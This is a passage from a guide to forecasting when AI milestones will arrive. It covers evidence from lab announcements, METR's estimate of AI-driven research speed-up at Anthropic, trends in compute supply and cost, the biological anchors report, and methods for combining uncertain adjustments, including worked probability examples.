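where R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The powers add up to 1, so if one laboratory splits into two equal halves, each makes progress half as fast and the total stays the same. Now suppose a fifth laboratory joins four others of the same size. It brings new researchers, but the five have to share the chips that the four had before. Total labour rises by 25% and total progress by only 13%.

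### Find out who is working on it

Papers are the easiest evidence to find, but they show what a group was doing months earlier, and a company has little reason to publish a method that gives it a lead. Hiring is more current and costs money, so several specialists joining one laboratory is a better sign than an executive's interview. Companies sometimes estimate in their system cards how much AI is speeding up their own research. A new company's stated purpose can also help identify who is working on a problem, as with Sutton's Oak Lab and continual learning.

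A forecaster can judge how much weight to give an announcement by comparing how often a laboratory would make it if the work were serious and if it weren't. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that a laboratory is seriously pursuing an idea, and estimates that serious laboratories would announce such work 60% of the time and that others would mention it 20% of the time to attract investors or staff. After an announcement, the chance rises to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56%. A paper, a press release and a conference talk about the same project are one piece of evidence, so the forecaster should make this adjustment only once.

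Laboratories usually set target dates on the assumption that no unexpected obstacle will turn up. OpenAI, for example, hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028. It is safer to treat such a date as an early percentile of the forecast for that laboratory than as the median.

Companies can also understate what they have. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already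 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies often write public statements with regulators, investors and rivals in mind, so a forecaster should consider whether each audience gives the company a reason to raise or lower the number.

### Check whether the baseline already includes the work

A trend in the performance of the best available system already reflects the benefit of several competitors, because it follows whichever laboratory is ahead at the time.

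The discovery rate of about 10% a year from the last section also applies to the whole field, because it came from counting breakthroughs by anyone. Multiplying it by the number of laboratories would therefore be a mistake. Growth in the search can justify a higher rate. If effective effort on the missing method is now twice its average over the years in the count, the yearly chance rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In the running example, with a 30% chance that the milestone needs a new method, that moves the median from March 2031 to late 2030 and the 90th percentile from spring 2042 to about 2038.

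A new entrant is a reason to adjust the baseline date if it brings talent, chips or an approach that the field lacked. A company that moves 50 researchers from one project to another may give reason to adjust the forecast for a particular idea, but the move takes effort away from other work and adds nothing to the field's total effort.

A baseline built from one laboratory's own plan does not account for any competing laboratories, so the forecaster should apply the first-arrival formula in full, with the corrections for shared obstacles and duplicated work.

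### Count research done by AI as added effort

The largest recent change in research effort may come from AI systems themselves. The best evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

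The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other laboratories' models lowers the ratio to 1.4.

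METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure when they revised their forecasts.

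The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely does research alone, though there were early signs of more independent work.

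Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR controlled its conclusions and could state which ones depended on redacted material, but it admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team and Anthropic's staff were each divided on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The 80% is therefore an informed guess, though the benchmark trend is fairly solid. A forecaster should use METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, since the narrower confidence interval does not account for most of these doubts.

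A speed-up enters the first-arrival formula as a multiplier on the laboratory's hazard rate. In the example of five laboratories with a 20% chance each, a 1.7-fold speed-up at one of them raises the chance of a success that year from 67% to 72%. The same speed-up at all five raises it to 85%. If there is a 50% chance that the idea can't yet work for anyone, and faster research doesn't remove that obstacle, a speed-up at all five raises the total only from 46% to 49%.

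### Weigh the other explanations

Anthropic may just have been catching up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year apart. If so, the frontier has sped up only once, and a trend fitted to the years since 2024 already includes that speedup.

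METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth as a reason why it might have overestimated the acceleration, and Naam also attributes much of the public gain to catching up. But catching up doesn't explain why the redacted evidence led METR to credit AI with most of the present acceleration. METR's account also has a weakness, because it requires other causes to fade as AI's contribution grows, while the overall pace stays roughly the same. That could happen if keeping up the faster pace takes more and more effort, but it is a slight coincidence.

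Part of the change could also have been a single jump. In dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a refitted version of METR's chart shows a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data count against a jump alone, but this combination fits quite well. The distinction matters because the present score already includes any jump, so only the new slope affects the remaining wait. For a milestone two years away at the old pace, the different estimates imply these waits:

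| Estimate of the new pace | Multiple of the old pace | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 22 months |
| With other laboratories' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| After a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 15 months |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 13 months |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 8 months |

1.4 seems a better starting point than 1.9 for forecasting when anyone will first reach the milestone, because gains that only let Anthropic catch up with its rivals don't bring that date closer.

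Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training*, but experiments use computing power too, and a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more of it. In Greenblatt's formula, labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, each would need to rise only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that in that case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change, although they don't settle how much is due to AI.

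This argument doesn't change the estimate of the recent pace, but it implies that the future pace will depend more on chips. A company can move computing power from customers to researchers for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

### Ask whether the speed-up can continue

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

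1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of it, and the growth of training compute hasn't changed, then doubling total progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9.
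3. Researchers use up the easy improvements first. After months at the faster pace, each new improvement takes more work, so the factor needed today is perhaps 10.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would not achieve as much, because they would get in each other's way. The same objection applies to ten copies of one AI model, which also share their training and probably many of their blind spots.

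In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. The polls are weak support for Cotra's figure, because they consisted of emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to an Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic also reported a more objective measure, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

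The third step in Cotra's argument can support either a fast or a slow forecast, depending on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. If AI already gives researchers a tenfold boost and the next model gives them far more, progress could keep accelerating. But if improvements get harder quickly, even a growing boost might only maintain the present pace. Suppose each generation of AI makes research twice as fast, and the first generation takes 12 months. The next two take 9 months and then less than 7 if each needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but 15 months and then almost 19 if each needs 2.5 times as much.

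METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. In a toy model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating progress. Nobody outside the laboratories can check yet whether it can. McCandlish himself says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

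For most milestones, it seems reasonable to split the forecast. Suppose the running example's baseline comes from public models released before most of the speed-up. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI now makes the whole frontier advance 1.7 times as fast, and a 60% chance that the old trend continues. The 10th percentile then moves from the start of 2028 to October 2027, the median from the start of 2030 to June 2029, and the 90th percentile from the start of 2036 to August 2034. If the baseline is a four-month doubling time fitted to the newest models, it already includes some of the speed-up, so the 40% should be lower. If the baseline is the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the forecaster should make no adjustment, because METR's report was the main reason for that forecast.

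## Adjust for trends in cost and computing supply

Faster research still needs computing power for experiments and for training the next model. The amount a laboratory gets depends on the price of computation and how much the laboratory spends, so a change in either trend can move a milestone's date.

### Separate price, spending and running cost

People often say that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive without specifying which cost they mean. The *price of computation* is what a company pays for a given number of calculations. *Spending* is the total it pays for computation. The *running cost* is what it pays to run a finished model on a task. These can move in different directions at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that computing costs were plummeting, but usage was growing so fast that total spending kept rising.

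Price and spending together determine how much computing power a laboratory has:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in calculations per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, so a forecaster who tracks only chip prices will miss most of it.

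Running cost matters mainly for milestones whose wording requires affordability.

### Convert growth into years

If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, then

years = log(required growth) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a milestone needs a hundred times today's training compute. Reaching that level would take 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and 4.2 years at threefold annual growth. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, by a factor of 1.49 a year, it would take 11.5 years.

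The forecaster has to know whether the requirement refers to raw computing power or to effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold each year, and a hundredfold increase takes only 1.7 years.

### Put a slower trend into the forecast

To avoid double counting, the forecaster adjusts only for a change in the growth of computing power. Let *s* be the share of progress that comes from growth in computing power, and *r* the fraction by which that growth falls. Then

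stretch factor = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* × *r*)

If half of progress comes from computing power and growth in computing power falls by a quarter, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.125), or 1.14, so the remaining time lengthens by 14%. In the running example, the median moves from the start of 2030 to June 2030, and the 90th percentile moves from the start of 2036 to April 2037.

The fall in growth has to be measured in doublings per year. A quarter fewer doublings turns fivefold annual growth into 3.3-fold growth, not 3.75-fold. A drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth is a fall of 43%, not 50%. With *s* at one half, that fall lengthens the remaining time by 27%.

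The value of *s* depends on how much a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has an *s* of 1 in its main model, where time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. When the paper adds researchers' labour to the model, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, so *s* is about 0.9. With that value, a fall of a quarter in the growth of computing power would lengthen the remaining time by 29%, twice as much as in the first calculation.

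A slowdown that starts in a future year delays later dates more than earlier ones, because it affects only the time after it starts. The same paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing power keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the slowdown delays them by seven years, because the higher success rate takes longer to reach and more of the wait falls in the slow period. These dates assume the old seven-month doubling time, so they are too late to use now, but the pattern applies to any baseline. If growth in the running example dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold at the start of 2029, with *s* at one half, the 10th percentile would stay at the start of 2028, the median would move to April 2030, and the 90th percentile would move to late 2037.

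The paper also checked whether more training compute reliably lengthens time horizons. It compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off among the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven, though two families are weak evidence for such a large difference.

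### Compare the trends in supply

Epoch AI tracks several measures of computing supply, and they imply very different waits. Most figures in the table come from its trends page. The record for computing capacity comes from its data on the largest sites, and the record for power comes from its *AI data centers*.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 2.9 years |
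| Record computing capacity at one site | 3.3× | 3.9 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
| Record power capacity at one site | 2.3× | 5.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 11.5 years |

The trend in training compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, and finds 4.4-fold annual growth in a longer series starting in 2010. But training compute can't outgrow chip production forever. Growth in the computing power of chips sold has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

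Leading laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, and that spending on computing grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If all three companies increased their spending at OpenAI's rate, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, their computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Starting from a 25% share, they would need all of the world's AI computing power by around the end of 2027 if the total grew 2.5-fold a year. Other companies will keep some of it, so the laboratories' growth has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

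Speeding up production would be extremely expensive. Axios put AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, 2.5-fold growth in new capacity requires 1.7 times the spending, or about $1.2 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a roughly similar figure of over $1 trillion for that year. Fivefold growth would require $2.3 trillion in 2027 and almost $8 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI says such an acceleration would require "dramatic economic changes".

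Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Construction time could limit growth sooner. Companies could once rent the few chips they needed, but now they have to build data centres, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow growth, partly because a cautious company will expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the results before paying for the next one. If each tenfold step took 2.1 years and the steps didn't overlap, computing power would grow threefold a year. Electricity limits computing somewhat less than the growth in power capacity suggests, because computing capacity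 at the record sites has grown faster than their power capacity.

Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute, but they may soon stop doing so. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Removing the factor of 1.4 would reduce fivefold annual growth to about 3.6-fold, which is about a fifth slower on a log scale. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of all scaling since 2018, which would make the slowdown larger. Developers could make up for some of it by using more chips at once.

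These figures make it reasonable to assume that training compute keeps growing fivefold until about 2028 and threefold after that. The time remaining after 2028 would then lengthen by 19% if *s* is one half, or by 40% if it is 0.9. A forecaster who expects the milestone in 2027 needs no adjustment, because companies have already ordered or built most of the chips they will use by then.

### Allow for disagreement about algorithms

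Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more than estimates of training compute. The threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten cites comes from Epoch AI, and John Crox used it in a 2025 review of earlier forecasts. The time-horizon paper estimates about 3.5-fold from METR's data, but with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model used an older estimate for image recognition of 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

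The disagreement affects *s*. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve 1.9-fold, training compute accounts for about 71% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms improve 37-fold, it accounts for 31%. If training compute grew a quarter more slowly, the remaining time would lengthen by 22% in the first case and 8% in the second, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

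### Find the cost of a completed task

Running costs seem to be collapsing if one looks at the price of a token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes. For a fixed level of performance, Epoch AI's summary of its research gives price falls of between ninefold and 900-fold a year. A customer who wants a finished piece of work may see nothing like that, because

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

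Suppose the price per token falls tenfold in a year, while a newer system reasons at greater length, uses eight times as many tokens per attempt, and raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. The cost per completed task falls by only 36%. If the new system uses 12.5 times as many tokens, the cost doesn't fall at all. The formula assumes that a failed attempt can succeed on retrying, which METR's results for GPT-5 show is often untrue.

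The steep falls in cost are for abilities that AI systems already had a year ago, while a forecaster usually cares about a task that only the newest and most expensive systems can do. METR's expenditure horizon is closer to what the forecaster needs because it compares what people and AI systems achieve for the same money, but the measure is too new to show a trend.

Scarcity may also keep prices up. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world can supply grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. Supply is, however, growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

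The growth formula gives the date when use becomes affordable if the required fall in cost replaces the required growth. Suppose the first system that can complete a month-long software project uses $200,000 of computing per project, and a programmer charges $24,000 (160 hours at $150). The system's cost has to fall 8.3-fold to match the programmer's price. If it falls ninefold a year, this takes just under a year. If the cost of a completed task fell only as fast as the price of chips, it would take more than five years. For a milestone that requires affordability, the choice between token prices and task prices can therefore matter more than any adjustment for computing supply.

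### Decide how far to trust a cost trend

Two simple rules describe how technologies get cheaper. *Moore's law*, originally a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, has a general form in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

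The two rules give similar forecasts as long as production grows steadily. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They found that the rules usually performed about equally well, because cumulative production tended to follow a smooth exponential. The test favored Wright's law in one respect, because it used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

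Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips imply that cost falls about 26% with each doubling of cumulative production, if cumulative production grows as fast as sales. If that growth slowed from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year, performance per dollar would improve 1.22-fold a year under Wright's law, but still 1.49-fold under Moore's law. Wright's law is therefore the better choice for forecasting the effects of a cap on chip production or a collapse in investment, but only if production causes the savings. Lower prices can also increase production by leading people to buy more.

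Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong Moore's law is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year's surprise permanently moves the starting point for the next. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *τ* the number of years ahead, then

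expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster. A forecaster can estimate *K* from the technology's own history.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates in the records of 53 technologies, each using six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as in this simple version because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Using more past data improved the forecasts. In the forecasts that reached furthest ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

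They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. For a technology that improves as fast as AI chips, their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.32. The table uses the simple formula with ten years of past data.

| Years ahead | Improvement on trend | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.0× to 2.3× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 2.4× to 23× |
| 10 | 54× | 9× to 340× |

The ranges should be wider, since Epoch AI's trend covers only about three years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a trend fitted to either period alone would have been badly wrong.

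For this test, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore describe how reliably an improving technology keeps improving, and can't be used to predict whether a new one will improve at all.

For AI, errors in the price trend matter less than the table suggests. If performance per dollar after five years were a third of what the trend predicted, a laboratory whose computing power was growing fivefold a year would be only about eight months behind the forecast. Spending is a bigger source of uncertainty because it supplies most of the growth and depends on decisions by investors and executives, which can't be predicted from the record of falling technology costs.

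Spending also has a ceiling, which Epoch AI built into its 2023 model. The model compares projected effective compute with an estimate of what transformative AI would need. Investment grows quickly until it nears a small share of the world economy, between about 0.01% and 1.5%, and then can grow only as fast as the economy. The median date was 2029, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Such a ceiling should produce a long tail, because a system still out of reach when investment growth slows may take decades longer. The model's output also depends heavily on its settings. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a median of 2033 from the same model.

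### Learn from the biological anchors report

For decades, forecasters have used trends in affordable computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

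Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called *biological anchors*, is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated the computing power needed to train a human-level system as a weighted average of several guesses, most of them based on the human brain. She then projected how fast effective compute would grow as hardware got cheaper, spending rose and algorithms improved, and found when it would reach the required amount. Her median date was about 2053.

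The main problem with the forecasts was their growth rates, though critics mostly attacked the anchors, one of which counted all the computation in animal brains over all of evolution. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. The table compares the yearly growth in the forecasts by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, with the later figures that Crox took from Epoch AI.

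| Input | Growth in the forecasts | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and chip prices fairly accurately, which was impressive given how much companies have since spent. They didn't account for the fact that training runs would get longer, which explains much of the gap in the first row. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error.

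Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. By the growth formula, closing that gap takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, and correcting only the growth in computing power gives 18. The full models are more complicated but give a similar result. Davidson's version, which added AI's help with research, had a median of 2043, and Crox's corrected inputs moved it to 2030. The original inputs have proved wrong so far, but nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right.

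Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models built between 2012 and 2019. The computing power needed to match the 2012 model halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image recogniser was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the big savings on it.

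Even without her downward adjustment, the formula would have given about 18 years, so most of the error came from choosing an unrepresentative task. A forecaster should measure algorithmic progress on work as close as possible to the milestone. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges. A range of 1.3-fold to threefold for algorithmic progress alone would have given a wait of about 13 to 22 years. The report instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

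## Combine the adjustments into one forecast

When a forecaster combines several adjustments, adding every delay in full usually gives a date that is far too late, because it treats every obstacle as certain when some may never appear.

### Choose a rule for each factor

The right rule depends on how the factor affects the work.

| How the factor works | What to do with each possible date | Example |
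|---|---|---|
| It causes the same delay whenever it occurs | Add the delay | A required year of testing |
| It slows all the remaining work | Multiply the remaining time | Slower growth in computing power |
| The milestone needs it as well as something else | Take the later of the two dates | Enough scale and a new learning method |
| It can produce the milestone by itself | Take the earlier of the two dates | A second laboratory, or a second method |
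| It may turn out not to exist | Make a forecast for each possible world and weight the forecasts by probability | A law that may not pass |

Factors of the same kind also have to be combined. Pauses of six months and a year add up to 18 months if one follows the other, but only to a year if they run at the same time. Stretches multiply, because the second also lengthens the time that the first added. If slower growth in computing power lengthens the remaining time by 14% and a waiting rule lengthens it by 26%, together they lengthen it by 44% (1.14 × 1.26 ≈ 1.44).

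When a forecast has both a stretch and a pause, the forecaster should multiply by the stretch first and then add the pause, because a one-year ban on training lasts a year however scarce chips are. A three-year wait that doubles and then gains a one-year pause becomes seven years. Adding the pause first gives eight, because it wrongly doubles the pause to two years.

### Apply the rules to whole spreads

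Applying these rules to the medians alone is quicker but inaccurate, because a project's median time is generally not the sum of its stages' medians. Suppose a project has two successive stages, each with a constant hazard rate and a median of one year. The chance of finishing both within two years is only 40%, and the median for the whole project is 2.4 years. A stage can run many years over its median but can't finish more than one year under it, so slow stages add more time than fast ones save. Averages can be summed, so the project takes about 2.9 years on average, with each stage taking about 1.4.

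Taking the latest or earliest of several medians can also give the wrong combined median. Suppose a milestone has three independent requirements, and the wait for each follows a lognormal curve with a median of three years and a *spread* of 0.7 (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait). The latest of the three medians is three years, but the chance of meeting all three requirements by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the median wait for all three is 5.3 years. If any one requirement were enough, the chance of reaching the milestone within three years would be 87.5%, and the median wait would be 1.7 years.

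### Work through an example

Take a baseline with a median of three years and the same spread of 0.7. Its 10th percentile is 1.2 years away and its 90th is 7.4, a somewhat narrower range than in the running example. The forecaster has considered four factors:

- Slower growth in computing power stretches the remaining time by a factor of 1.14.
- There is a 30% chance that the milestone needs a new method, which would double the remaining time.
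- There is a 25% chance of a law that stops work for one year. For simplicity, the law applies from the start.
- Competing laboratories change nothing, because the trend behind the baseline already contains them.

The first factor is certain, so it raises the median to 3.42 years in every scenario. The two uncertain factors produce four possible scenarios. If these factors are independent, the chance of needing neither a new method nor a pause is 0.7 × 0.75, or 52.5%, and the chances of the other three scenarios can be calculated the same way.

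| World | Chance of this world | Median wait | Chance of arrival within 4.44 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method, no law | 52.5% | 3.4 years | 65% |
| Law only | 17.5% | 4.4 years | 50% |
| New method only | 22.5% | 6.8 years | 27% |
| New method and law | 7.5% | 7.8 years | 16% |

The last column comes from the lognormal curve. If *m* is the median wait in years before adding any pause, and *d* is the length of the pause, then

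chance of arrival within *t* years = Φ(ln((*t* − *d*) ÷ *m*) ÷ 0.7)

where Φ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Weighting the four results by the chances of their worlds gives 50%, so 4.44 years is the combined median. The forecaster finds it by trying different values of *t*, and finds the other percentiles in the same way.

| Years from today | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
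|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Adjustments weighted by probability | 1.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Every obstacle in full | 3.8 | 7.8 | 17.8 |

The bottom row describes only the fourth world, where the median is 3 × 1.14 × 2 + 1 = 7.8 years. The forecaster gave that world a 7.5% chance, so presenting its median as the forecast would be badly wrong.

Two shortcuts come closer. Adding the median effect of each obstacle gives 3.4 years, which is too early because an obstacle with less than a 50% chance has a median effect of zero. Adding the average effects gives 4.7 years, only about three months too late, but doesn't give the other percentiles.

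Recomputing the forecast without each factor in turn shows which one deserves more research. Without the law, the median is 4.2 years and the 90th percentile is 11.4. Without the possible new method, they are 3.7 and 8.7. A forecaster with limited time should therefore research the new method first.

The forecast assumes that the law applies from the start, which affects only the early dates. If the law took effect after two years, the 10th percentile would be 1.6 years instead of 1.8, because the law would not apply to the earliest arrivals. The median and the 90th percentile would stay the same.

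### Simulate the forecast

With five or six uncertain factors there are dozens of worlds, and a simulation is easier than a formula. A spreadsheet can run this one:

1. Draw a random number *z* from a standard normal distribution and set the wait to 3 × e^(0.7*z*) years.
2. Multiply the wait by 1.14.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.30, double the wait.
4. Draw another random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.25, add one year.
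5. Record the result and repeat the whole process 100,000 times.
6. Sort the results. The 10,000th is the 10th percentile, the 50,000th is the median and the 90,000th is the 90th percentile.

A thousand runs aren't enough, because the typical random error would be about six weeks in the median and half a year in the 90th percentile. With 100,000 runs, these errors fall to about five days and two and a half weeks.

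The same procedure can handle the other rules. For a second requirement, each run draws a second date and keeps the later one, and for an alternative route it keeps the earlier one. Each run can also draw a new value for an uncertain input. A forecaster who can't decide whether slower computing adds 8% or 22% to the wait can have step 2 pick a value between them. The simulation doesn't correct for the forecaster's own overconfidence, which calls for a wider final range.

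### Allow for factors that affect each other

The speed of the trend, the need for a new method and the chance of a law are probably related, although the example treats them as unrelated. A simple test is to imagine learning the answer to one question and ask whether it would change the estimate for another. If it would, the second estimate should vary between runs of the simulation, depending on the first answer in each run.

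The link between fast progress and legislation is one example. Suppose the law has a 40% chance in runs where the baseline wait is under three years and a 10% chance in the others. The average chance is still 25%, but now the law mostly delays early arrivals, which narrows the range slightly.

A law might also discourage investors, who would then pay for fewer chips. If the stretch from slower computing rises from 1.14 to 1.3 in scenarios where the law passes, both the median and the 90th percentile move later.

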